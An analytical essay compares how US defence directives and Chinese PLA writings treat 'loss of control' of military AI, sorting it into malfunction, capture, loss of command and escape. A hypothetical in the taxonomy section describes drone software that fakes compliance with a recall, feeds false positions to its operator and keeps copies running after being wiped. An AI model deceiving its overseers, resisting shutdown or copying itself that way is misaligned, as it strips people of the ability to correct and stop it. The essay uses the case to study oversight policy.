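# What Military Writings on the Control of AI Show About the Beliefs of Defence Establishments

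## What militaries write about controlling AI, and what losing control can mean

Officers and defence officials in China and the United States regularly write that artificial intelligence (AI) must stay under human control, but they do not always say what they think would happen otherwise. A military warning that AI may become uncontrollable could refer to a missile whose software mistakes a bus for a tank, or to a headquarters where colonels approve whatever the computer proposes. It could also refer to a system that keeps running after its operators have tried to shut it down, which is the case that troubles many AI safety researchers.

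A rival government has practical reasons to care what a military means when it warns of losing control of AI. An army that fears faulty weapons will presumably field them once they pass their tests. An army that fears for its commanders' authority may keep people in the approval chain even where this slows decisions, and a rival planning to fight it would benefit from knowing that. If an army fears AI that escapes everybody's control, the two sides share a danger and perhaps have something to negotiate. The warning could also be for show, or an attempt to slow the other side down.

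American officials already make claims about what China believes, as in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), a Department of Defense report to Congress. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military* quotes the report as saying that China "believes" the next revolution in military affairs will come when armed forces fully integrate AI, big data and advanced computing.

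### Two bodies of writing

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, headed by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, reports that by August 2026 the commission had shrunk to two members, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Many of the Chinese texts on controlling AI appear in the commission's official newspaper, PLA Daily. Lim counted 967 AI-related articles in the paper in 2018 and 2,513 in 2025. The paper publishes nothing without institutional approval, but officers and military academics sign the theory articles, and its articles do not have the force of orders.

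Outsiders can read only part of the doctrine behind the newspaper. The Strategist's *China military watch* uses a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to summarize how the PLA produces this doctrine. The Party first sets out a "military guiding theory" that draws on Marx and on China's leaders from Mao to Xi, and the commission then develops strategic principles and a military strategy. The PLA does not disclose its military strategic guideline, according to NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute. Foreign analysts therefore work from the newspaper, textbooks and the government's white papers.

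Much of this literature divides the history of war into three stages, which Iida traces through Chinese sources in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*. In mechanized warfare, armies win by physical destruction, with tanks, ships and aircraft. In informatized warfare, they win by using information better than the enemy does, and a cyberattack may paralyze the enemy's chain of command without any shooting. The PLA calls the next stage intelligentized warfare, in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, gave dates for these stages in a 2020 article that Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines* translates in part. He wrote that mechanization was the main goal in the 1950s, that informatization joined it in the 1990s, and that Xi Jinping added intelligentization.

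The newest term, "intelligentized warfare", rose quickly in Chinese military writing. China's 2015 defence white paper described war as moving towards informatization, and the 2019 edition placed intelligentized warfare "on the horizon". Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, finds that *The Science of Military Strategy 2020*, from the PLA's National Defense University, already treats it as the dominant model of future conflict.

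PLA authors disagree about how much AI will change war. Iida suggests that this is because they expect different things of AI. Those who expect machines to match or pass human intelligence fairly soon foresee a wholly different kind of war, while those who expect gradual progress foresee a better version of informatized war. An author who thinks AI will remain an assistant also has little reason to worry that it will escape human control.

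Doing without AI is hardly an option in these texts. Iida found no argument that AI would have only a minor effect on the military. PLA Daily's October article on where military AI is heading, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), opens with a line from Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, that once technical progress serves military ends, it forces changes in how armies fight, often against the commander's will. An author who starts from that premise can hardly propose abstaining from AI, so control has to come from managing the machines. PLA authors also don't assume that the machines make command easier. PLA Daily's November article, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), begins with the claim that AI has hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain of command rather than removing it.

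The central US text is a different kind of document, a directive, which sets policy, delegates authority and assigns responsibilities. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a version from 2012. Under the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the secretary or deputy secretary must approve a directive of this type. ("Department of War" has been a secondary title of the Department of Defense since September 2025.) According to the Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions About DoD Issuances*, such documents are not "guidance" but bind the parts of the department to which they apply, and an office that wants an exception must raise the matter with whoever is responsible for the document.

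A directive binds only the department, and a later secretary can rewrite or cancel it. A statute would be harder to undo. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The comparison is uneven because a PLA academic writing about the wars of the 2040s is free to speculate, while the drafters of a weapons rule are not, or at least have no reason to. If they leave out AI that escapes human control, the omission may reflect the genre more than their beliefs.

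### Four kinds of lost control

Control over an AI system can fail in at least four ways. In a malfunction, the system fails to do what its designers built it to do, but does not resist correction. In a capture, an enemy or another unauthorized party takes control of the system. In a loss of command, the system works, but decisions or responsibility pass from the authorized commander to the machine. In an escape, the system successfully resists human attempts to correct, contain or shut it down.

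Four questions help to tell them apart.

| | Malfunction | Capture | Loss of command | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What causes the loss? | A fault in the design, the data or the handling | An intruder | People who hand over decisions, or stop checking them | The system's own behaviour |
| Does the system work against correction? | No | Only because the intruder makes it | No | Yes |
| Does switching it off end the problem? | Usually, until someone restarts it unrepaired | For that system, if the switch still answers to its owner | Not for long, if the staff can no longer work without it | Only if people reach every copy |
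| How far can the harm spread? | To systems with the same fault | To systems the intruder can enter | To every decision that runs through the machine | To whatever the system can reach, with no limit fixed in advance |

To illustrate the differences, suppose an army sends a swarm of forty armed drones running shared software to attack enemy fuel trucks on a mountain road, but the drones destroy the wrong convoy.

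Suppose the developers trained the recognition software on pictures taken in summer. Snow now covers the road, and the software labels a line of aid lorries as fuel trucks. The operator notices the error on her screen and sends the recall, and the drones that have not yet fired turn back. This malfunction has killed people, and every other swarm with the same software has the same fault, but the recall worked and engineers can retrain the software.

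In the capture version, the software recognizes trucks correctly, but an enemy unit has broken into the radio link. The unit sends the swarm new coordinates and new codes that lock the operator out, so her recall has no effect. The enemy unit is now working against correction, but it is a group of people and can redirect only the swarms it has broken into.

A commander can lose command of an operation even when all the equipment works. For example, a planning program might rank several hundred targets overnight, including a line of enemy fuel trucks heading to a hospital under an arrangement that diplomats reached the evening before. The trucks meet every criterion in the program. The commander has a few seconds for each target and presses "approve". The drones hit the trucks the program chose, but nobody at headquarters can truthfully claim to have decided on the attack. The recall button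 worked throughout, but nobody had a reason to press it. The commander could switch the program off that night, but staff who have arranged their working day around it will probably switch it on again in the morning.

The escape version starts like the malfunction, with aid lorries in the snow and an operator who sends the recall. But here training rewarded completed strikes, so the software treats a recall as another obstacle. It acknowledges the order, sends false positions to the operator's screen and carries out the attack. When technicians wipe the ground station, copies that the software had placed on a supply unit's servers go on directing drones. This counts as escape because the software acted against correction and succeeded, without any enemy breaking in. It need not be conscious or hate anyone. If the technicians had found the copies in time, the attempt would have failed and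 the army would still have been in control.

Real cases will be harder to classify. A dead radio also makes a recall fail, but that is a malfunction because nothing is working to defeat the recall. If the enemy fools the recognition software with painted decoys, the enemy has caused the error without controlling anything, so this too is closer to malfunction than to capture. The Department of Defense does not make this distinction. Its definition of "failure" includes coding errors, decoys and enemy cyberattacks. The boundary between malfunction and loss of command can also blur. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports a PLA Daily warning about models that alter facts to match their users' biases, a software fault that damages the commander's judgement.

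Because "losing control" can mean malfunction, capture, loss of command or escape, the remedy an author proposes is often a better clue to the meaning than the wording of the warning. Authors who ask for more testing are probably thinking of malfunction, and those who ask for encryption and tamper-proof hardware are thinking of capture. Rules on who must approve a strike suggest a concern with loss of command. A concern with escape calls for measures that would work even if the system acted to defeat them, such as cutting it off from networks or building a shutdown that does not run through its own software. A demand for an off switch is only weak evidence of concern about escape, since an off switch is also useful against an ordinary malfunction.

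### In, on and out of the loop

Military authors often describe human control by a person's place in a "loop", the cycle from spotting a target to firing on it. With a human in the loop, the machine needs approval for each action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves its actions or supervises it. For example, the operator of a drone swarm is in the loop if she releases each drone's weapon herself, and on the loop if she watches the swarm choose targets and can only recall it.

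Lim notes that PLA Daily writers use all three terms and describe commanders who delegate limited autonomy while keeping the authority to step in. Directive 3000.09 does not use the loop vocabulary, though its classes of weapon roughly match it. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. This confuses newcomers because the definition includes weapons with a human supervisor on the loop. There is little agreement on the term in any case, as Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

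The human's role can depend on the level of the decision. In a 2019 article summarized by Iida, Yuan Yun and two co-authors from the PLA's Academy of Military Science divide command into three levels. They would give AI systems command authority in air, missile and network defence, where people react too slowly, except in politically sensitive or unusually complex situations. They would also give AI part of the authority for planning campaigns. Humans would still decide when to start and end combat, and would control weapons that can cause mass casualties, even if AI improved rapidly.

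That seems to have been near the centre of Chinese opinion at the time. In a 2021 study for the American research organization CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed 52 articles from Chinese party, government and military media, published from late 2017 to 2020. Most of the writers wanted humans in command, above all at the strategic level, but would accept limited human control of machines at the tactical level. A minority expected machines to eventually replace humans completely, because future war would be too fast and too complex for people.

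Being in the loop does not guarantee control. The commander who spent a few seconds on each target was in the loop but had still lost command. A supervisor on the loop can stop a malfunction if she notices it early enough. She is much less able to stop capture or escape, because the intruder or the software may control what appears on her screen.

### Three readings of the warnings

There are three main ways to interpret the military authors' fears. On the reliability reading, they fear that weapons will err, break down or fall under enemy control. On the command reading, they fear that machines will work well but commanders will no longer decide. On the escape reading, at least some of them fear that AI will act against human control and succeed.

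Malfunction and capture are grouped here as one meaning of losing control because armies tend to treat them as a single engineering problem, which they address with testing and security. An intruder who takes over an AI system is a familiar kind of adversary, so a military can worry about one without believing anything new about AI.

The readings are compatible, and a single defence establishment may hold more than one. It employs test engineers, political officers and theorists of future war, whose interests differ. Even one author may fear both bad sensor data in this year's drones and the escape of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

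## The reliability reading: what the American directive on autonomous weapons says

On the American side, the case for the reliability reading rests mostly on the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The directive covers many ways for a weapon to go wrong. The weapon breaks, somebody misuses it, or an enemy interferes with it, but it never works against its own operators. If the department worried about AI escaping human control, a policy on machines that can kill without further orders would be a natural place to mention it, but neither the 2012 version nor the 2023 version does.

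The first page of both versions states the aim of minimizing the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The meaning of that aim therefore depends largely on how the glossary defines "failure" and "unintended engagement".

### Failures and unintended engagements

The directive's glossary defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or the system's inability to perform as its designers intended. It lists about a dozen causes, including human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, coding errors, degraded communications, cyberattacks, enemy infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals), decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Most of these are malfunctions, though a cyberattack or a compromised supplier could let an enemy capture the system. The list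 does not include a system resisting correction.

The list is open-ended. A drone that ignored a recall because its training had rewarded completed strikes would not be performing as intended, so the definition could cover a weapon that escapes human control. But the directive lists decoys, and it would probably also have listed weapons that fight their operators if the Department of Defense had considered them likely.

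An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. It includes unacceptable collateral damage. The 2012 version covered force "resulting in damage to" such people or objects. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch, which compared the two versions jointly with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, thinks the change narrows the term to strikes on the wrong target and leaves out harm that spreads from a strike on the right one. A Pentagon official told the group that the department had meant to broaden the term. Both versions include collateral damage, so the practical difference may be small. Under either wording, the harm comes from particular strikes and is limited to the area the weapons can affect.

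In 2023 the department added a sentence explaining that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, rather than never firing. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive and is now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), his clause-by-clause annotation of the new text, he comments that the department does not expect zero failures. Armies already think this way about shells that fail to explode. It is a much odder way to think about escape, where nobody can put a limit on the harm in advance and even one case may be unacceptable.

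### Testing, review and the waiver

The directive's remedies are mostly tests. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through verification and validation, which check that it meets its specification and suits its purpose. Testers must then try it in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. Any software change after the first operational tests requires more testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. The 2012 version required these measures to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated, but the 2023 version requires them only to "provide sufficient confidence", which both Scharre and Human Rights Watch regard as weaker.

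The directive's testing rules require testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". AI safety researchers sometimes use "emergent" for abilities or goals that a model acquires without anyone planning them. The Department of Defense meant something more ordinary in 2012, when the directive attributed such behaviour to the effects of complex operational environments. An example would be two drone swarms whose collision-avoidance rules lock them into circling each other. The 2023 version drops that attribution, which leaves the phrase more open, but it adds nothing about systems that pursue aims of their own. By the four questions, this is still malfunction, because the surroundings bring out a flaw in the design and the system does not resist repair.

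The new rules on reprogramming also assume that a system will accept correction. Before fielding a weapon, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. The directive treats speed as the difficulty and does not consider that the system might hide the behaviour or keep the old instructions.

To limit how far harm can spread, another rule requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a period and, since 2023, a geographic area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. However, the weapon applies these limits to itself, so they would help with a drone that has lost its target but not with software that had learned to disregard them.

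Some weapons also need approval from the top of the department. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve them before formal development begins. A second review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that it includes protection against tampering and cyberattack, and that the tests were realistic. Their list does not include checking whether the system might try to stop people from correcting it.

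Many weapons do not need this review. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at equipment rather than people. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* reports that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon and does not cover laboratory work or field experiments. In 2019 a spokesperson told the same outlet that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, but by 2023 officials would not comment on individual weapons.

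The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, the reviewers requested a waiver together, and it could not cover the legal review. Scharre notes that since 2023 any one of them may request it. A waiver can now also cover the legal review, although the armed services still have a separate duty to conduct one. The secretary must notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, under a provision summarized by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

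A waiver is reasonable if the danger is that a weapon may work less well than usual. A base that is running out of interceptors may prefer a poorly tested one to none. A waiver would be reckless for a system that people might be unable to stop, so allowing one suggests that the drafters were not thinking of such a system. This inference is modest, because governments under pressure also waive precautions against grave dangers.

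### Where "loss of control" appeared, and what replaced it

The phrase "loss of control" occurs eleven times in the 2012 directive and not at all in the 2023 one. A reader looking for concern about machines escaping human control could conclude that the department stopped worrying about it, or stopped admitting the worry. The table lists all eleven occurrences.

| What the clause governs | 2012 wording | 2023 wording |
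|---|---|---|
| Policy: how robust weapons must be | loss of control "to unauthorized parties" | failures |
| Policy: safeguards in hardware and software | loss of control "to unauthorized parties" | interference by unauthorized parties |
| Testing rules: their purpose | loss of control | failures |
| Review before development: the design | loss of control | failures |
| Review before development: the test plans | loss of control | interference by unauthorized parties |
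| Review before fielding: safeguards | loss of control | failures |
| Review before fielding: test results | loss of control | interference by unauthorized parties |
| Technology chief: standards for testing and safety | loss of control | interference by unauthorized parties |
| Technology chief: tests during development | loss of control | failures |
| Director of operational testing: evaluation | loss of control "to unauthorized parties" | failures |
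| Armed services: design of weapons | loss of control | failures |

Judged by the four questions, the three clauses with the longer phrase describe capture, because the weapon works against its owner only when an outsider makes it do so. The 2012 directive therefore called for anti-tamper mechanisms and information assurance, then the term for keeping data and systems secure.

The shorter phrase, which appears in eight clauses, is probably shorthand for the longer one, though it could mean many things if read alone. The testing rules open with the short form but refer back to the policy paragraph that contains the long one, and three other short forms appear next to requirements for anti-tamper mechanisms. The 2023 revision is stronger evidence, because in the three places where the department rewrote a short form instead of cutting it, the new wording refers to unauthorized parties interfering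 with the system. Different people drafted the revision ten years later, but they presumably knew what the department's policy had meant.

If the short form was meant more broadly, it would also cover a drone that keeps flying because its radio has died, which is still a malfunction. Read literally, it would cover escape too. But in most of the eleven clauses, loss of control is a possible result of a *failure*, and none of them describes a system acting to prevent people from correcting it.

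Counting words therefore overstates how much the department deleted. Its concern about capture grew even though it removed the phrase "loss of control". In seven places it ended the sentence at "failures", a term whose definition already includes cyberattacks. In four others it replaced the phrase with interference, which is broader than capture because a jammer can confuse a weapon without steering it. It also added four clauses on monitoring weapons so that they continue to "resist interference by unauthorized parties". Mentions of unauthorized parties rose from three to eight.

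The official who briefed Human Rights Watch and other groups in January 2023 said "control" was removed for "technical accuracy" and because the word had raised questions about what control means and how it differs from judgment. Human Rights Watch lists the deletion among the "problematic revisions", and the International Human Rights Clinic uses similar words in its summary. Both argue that "control" is the right word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to keep such weapons from doing harm.

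That is a complaint about people giving up their part in the use of force. Neither organization suggests that the department once feared rogue machines and has now hidden the fact. They are right that the department removed the word. But the example that Human Rights Watch quotes, the clause on robustness, was about outsiders taking over a weapon, so deleting it took little away from the operator's own control. The clinic's summary gives only the words "loss of control" and leaves out the mention of unauthorized parties, so readers could easily misunderstand what the 2012 text contained.

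### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both versions of the directive contain its best-known phrase, which requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre calls it a centerpiece of the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Other governments and campaigners more often speak of "meaningful human control", and Human Rights Watch reports that American diplomats have repeatedly objected to the word "control". Neither version of the directive explains what level is appropriate. Tan cites a 2016 statement at the United Nations in which the United States left the phrase vague on purpose, because the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill by Coons and Reed (2026), would still put the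 phrase into law.

The choice between "judgment" and "control" has practical consequences. A commander can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the type of target, the area and the hours of operation, and then have no further influence on the weapon. "Control" suggests that she could still call it back. A military that wants its weapons to keep working when the enemy jams its radios has an obvious reason to prefer "judgment".

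The clause on human judgment fits the reliability reading worst. A weapon could be perfectly reliable and leave the commander nothing to decide, and a department that feared only malfunction and capture would not need a rule against that. The clause is there partly because the department treats judgment as a matter of equipment and training. Operators need displays they can understand and must know what the system can't do, so that the weapon hits what they intended. But the clause also covers a loss of command without malfunction or intrusion, and in that respect "unreliable weapons and nothing more" is too strong. The clause doesn't support the escape reading either, since it places the duty on the people who design and use the weapon and does not concern a machine that rebels.

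### Does the off switch presuppose resistance?

The 2023 directive comes closest to addressing AI that escapes control where it repeats the department's five AI ethical principles, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020. People remain *responsible* for the AI they develop and use. The department tries to minimize unintended bias, so that its AI is *equitable*. AI must be *traceable*, so that staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, and *reliable*, with well-defined uses and testing throughout its life. Finally, AI must be *governable*. It must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and there must be an "ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

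The principle doesn't specify what causes "unintended behavior", so it would apply to a system that had begun to evade its operators. An engineer who feared escape could cite it to justify strong precautions. But it would apply equally to a turret that won't stop turning, and the rest of the directive suggests that this kind of malfunction is the main concern. The requirement that operators can switch functions off appears in the rules on the human-machine interface, next to clear displays and feedback on the system's status. It calls for "clear procedures", which suggests that the main risk is an operator who can't find the button or notices the problem too late. Operators of a supervised autonomous weapon must likewise be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, "including in the event of a weapon system failure".

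The directive does not require a cut-off that the software cannot interfere with, or tests in which a system would gain something by delaying a recall. Its drafters would have had reason to demand both if they had expected systems to resist. The engineering standards it refers to may call for independent cut-offs, but that would be for ordinary safety reasons.

One of the 2023 changes goes in the opposite direction. Under the 2012 policy, a supervised autonomous weapon could skip the senior review only if it defended a base or vehicle with people present. Scharre explains that this gave people physical access to the weapon, so they could, for instance, shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new version extends the exemption to networked defences with nobody on site. Breaking Defense points out that such a weapon may still fire if the network fails and the remote operator can no longer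 see what is happening or give orders. Having someone there to shut the weapon down by hand is about the best protection against software that ignores commands, and the department stopped requiring it for these weapons. It evidently judged that defending more places against missile attack was worth the extra risk of a malfunction.

The 2012 text also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from choosing new targets by itself if it lost radio contact. The 2023 text omits this rule. A weapon that could do this would now count as autonomous and might need senior review, so review has partly replaced the design requirement as the safeguard.

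### The Patriot accidents and the drafters

Nine years before the first directive, the US Army killed three friendly airmen in just the way the directive's definitions describe. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18. In both cases the system mistook the aircraft for an incoming missile. Breaking Defense still uses the 2003 misfires to illustrate what a technical glitch could do in a defence system with no supervisor on site.

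In the directive's terms, these were failures that led to unintended engagements. The machines misclassified what their radars detected, but they did not resist being switched off. The danger extended to other batteries of the same type. Neither version of the directive mentions the Patriot, and Scharre does not trace the policy to it in his notes, so the accidents are a precedent for this way of thinking but have not been shown to be its origin.

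Both versions of the directive exempt the Patriot's automatic mode, and similar defences against sudden or massed attacks, from senior review. The department knew that this kind of weapon had killed its own side's pilots and still judged ordinary testing, training and supervision enough. It apparently saw the accidents as a problem that engineers and crews could fix.

Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, shows a similar outlook in his comments on the 2023 text. He writes that much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target. He welcomes the new monitoring rules as a way to address the brittleness of AI, its tendency to fail when conditions change. He mentions machines controlling machines only once, as a joke. There is "no need to worry about bots controlling bots!" he writes, because the glossary defines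 an operator as a person.

Friendly fire remains a standard worry. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect civilians in allied countries and how it would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire.

### What a weapons directive could leave out

A defender of the escape reading can reply that none of this shows what the department believes about AI in general. According to a Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the directive exists so that the department can field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully. The department could have been deeply worried about superintelligent machines and still have had no reason to mention them in a directive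 about missiles and armed drones.

The directive's scope supports this objection. It does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or any autonomous system that is not a weapon, so it does not cover AI that writes code, defends networks or plans supply runs. An escape would more plausibly start in one of these systems than in a missile, because a missile's software has nowhere to copy itself. Tan doubts that the directive's categories clearly cover AI agents that plan and carry out operations in several steps. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

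The objection defeats any argument from silence. Directive 3000.09 might look much the same if every senior official in the department feared escape. But the department and the White House have also written about AI in general, where limited scope can't explain the silence, and most of that writing follows the same pattern. The ethical principles cover all of the department's AI, and the strongest requirement in them is still an off switch. In a 2021 memo, the department developed those principles into six tenets for "responsible AI". NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the tenets as mainly about oversight, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies.

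The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) covers AI throughout the national security agencies. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but does not address the possibility that the system might oppose the correction. Its definition of AI incident response lists technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks. Its provisions on shutdown require agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. This concern is close to the fear of capture, but it extends to suppliers as well as adversaries.

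One term in the memorandum, "steerability", has no equivalent in Directive 3000.09 and comes closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers. It means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. An official who asks for steerability has at least noticed that a system might pursue the wrong objectives, which is one condition for escape but far from sufficient.

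American officials know of the idea of very capable AI. Congress has told the department to set up a committee to prepare for AGI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI pursue what people intend. Hegseth may have meant little more than reliability, or he may have meant what the researchers mean and judged the danger tolerable. Either way, he did not treat misaligned AI as a reason to slow down.

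## The reliability reading: the faults that Chinese military authors find in AI

The Chinese evidence for the reliability reading comes from hundreds of articles rather than a single directive. Three studies by foreign researchers sample this writing, together covering January 2020 to July 2025. Officers, defence engineers and military academics often complain about AI, mostly about bad data, models that nobody can explain, and enemies who might fool a system or break into it. They also warn of losing control, but seldom or briefly, and when they name a cause it is usually a defect in the machine.

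### Three samples of Chinese writing

Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Takagi, a colonel on Japan's Joint Staff, picked that year because Xi Jinping had spoken of intelligentization at a Party congress the previous October. Of these articles, 132 dealt with the military use of AI. Forty of them discussed commanders' decisions, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 operations to influence what people think, and 10 ways of keeping track of the battlefield. Takagi does not count the articles that warn of dangers, writing only that "some" or "many" do.

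In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) searched a Chinese database for journal articles from 2020 to 2022, read 130 in full and concentrated on the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Twenty of the 59 came from the PLA or its academies, 16 from defence companies and institutes, and 12 from civilian universities.

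The newest of the three is a RAND review from March 2026, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues. It covers more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025. It draws on newspapers, state television, 16 journals and public statements by senior officers.

| | Bresnick | Takagi | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
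| Period | 2020–2022 | 2023 | January 2024–July 2025 |
| Texts | 130 journal articles, 59 of them in detail | All theory articles in PLA Daily, about 370 | More than 100 journal and news articles |
| Main complaints | Data, opaque models, cyberattack, sensors, communications, standards, testing | Data, enemy deception, the limits of language models, escalation, breaches of the laws of war | Scarce data, weak algorithms, officers who don't understand AI, cyberattack, errors of judgement |
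| Loss of human control | 2 of 20 listed concerns about trustworthiness | Among the dangers, without a count | "Little attention" |

The complaints come from people who want the tools to work. Some of the PLA Daily authors whom Takagi read expect AI to take over military decisions in three stages. At first it helps commanders, for instance by finding similar wars in history. Later, language models draft entire operational plans, and in the end AI dominates battlefield decisions. These authors cite AI's high scores in American law and biology exams as a sign that it could outdo most commanders. Others reply that AI cannot surpass human intelligence until a "technological singularity" arrives, and that humans will rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future.

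The enthusiasm has lasted. In a November 2026 article for PLA Daily, Zhang Xicheng compares intelligentized war to a quiz question that China must answer before its rivals do, and calls failing to answer the greatest risk. The problems he lists are commanders who run new equipment with old habits, data that don't connect, too few specialists, and systems that never leave the laboratory or the display stand. He does not list losing control of the machines, but an author urging China to hurry has little reason to dwell on dangers.

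### Where loss of control appears

Takagi's list of dangers includes unmanned weapons that lose control and act against their operator's intentions, a phrase that could also describe the drone swarm that faked its position to evade a recall. He also describes an article on weapons going out of control, whose author calls for preventing flaws in design and manufacture and warns against cutting a weapon off completely from human control. If the remedy is a better clue to an author's fears than the description of the danger, the call for sound manufacture is about malfunction, while the warning about human control is closer to loss of command.

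Other articles in the same sample describe AI that gets out of control on a complicated battlefield and kills innocent people indiscriminately. Their authors blame the machine's lack of consciousness, ethics, empathy and understanding of the laws of war, and they want a human in the loop to regulate its behaviour. They fear a machine that understands too little, which is nearly the opposite of software clever enough to outwit its operators.

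Uncontrollability is also a small part of Bresnick's material. He lists twenty examples of what Chinese experts say about the trustworthiness of AI. Eight concern explainability (whether people can understand why a model gave a particular answer), four predictability, three reliability, two robustness and security, one bias, and two controllability. These are only examples, so their proportions could mislead. His notes are more informative because they identify the papers. He cites thirteen different articles for the entries on explainability and two for those on controllability. Elsewhere, when discussing the danger of wars escalating, he cites a third article on controllability, by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun.

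The controllability entry that humans may be unable to control AI systems totally, and that this could endanger society, comes close to describing escape. A defender of the escape reading can fairly cite it. However, it is based on an article about crimes involving AI weapons and another about the law of war, and lawyers can write about incomplete control without having any particular failure in mind. The entry would also cover a defective drone that nobody can recall.

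Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors pay little attention to "uncontrolled AI agency", political instability, escalation, or the spread of weapons of mass destruction, all of which Western specialists discuss. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence carried out the review, so its staff presumably knew what to look for. They also found no PLA work devoted to making AI "politically reliable", although other Chinese agencies regulate what AI may say about the armed forces. They guess that the PLA takes the political reliability of its systems for granted. The PLA would probably not do so if it expected AI to develop aims of its own.

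The absence is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because of where the reviewers searched. The journals they searched include *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence*. An engineer describing a new way for drones to spot small targets has no reason to discuss AI that escapes control, whatever he believes about it. The reviewers could get only abstracts for some journals, and a passing worry would not appear in an abstract. They say they can't tell whether PLA researchers lack interest in the subject, discuss it only in classified journals, or leave it to civilians.

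What a study finds about escalation may depend on which texts it chooses. Wang and colleagues found little about it, while most of the scholars Bresnick cites think that new technology could make wars more likely or harder to contain. Chinese opinion may have changed between 2022 and 2024, but a simpler explanation is that Bresnick searched for "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", words that authors worried about escalation would use. None of his search terms referred to losing control. Takagi, who included every theory article in one newspaper instead of filtering by search term, is the one who ranks loss of control high among the dangers. Loss of control may therefore be a more common topic in PLA writing than the two journal studies suggest, even if the authors mean defective weapons by it.

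"Losing control" (失控) can also refer to something much more ordinary, such as a soldier's use of his phone. *莫让“AI帮手”成泄密缺口* (何 and 陈, 2026), a PLA Daily report, describes a soldier in China's paramilitary police who wanted a chatbot to improve his training plan. He was about to type in his unit's assessment standards for a five-kilometre armed run when his platoon leader stopped him. A leader of the unit then says that soldiers should use AI without crossing the line or "losing control". The unit responded with a card listing things to check before typing.

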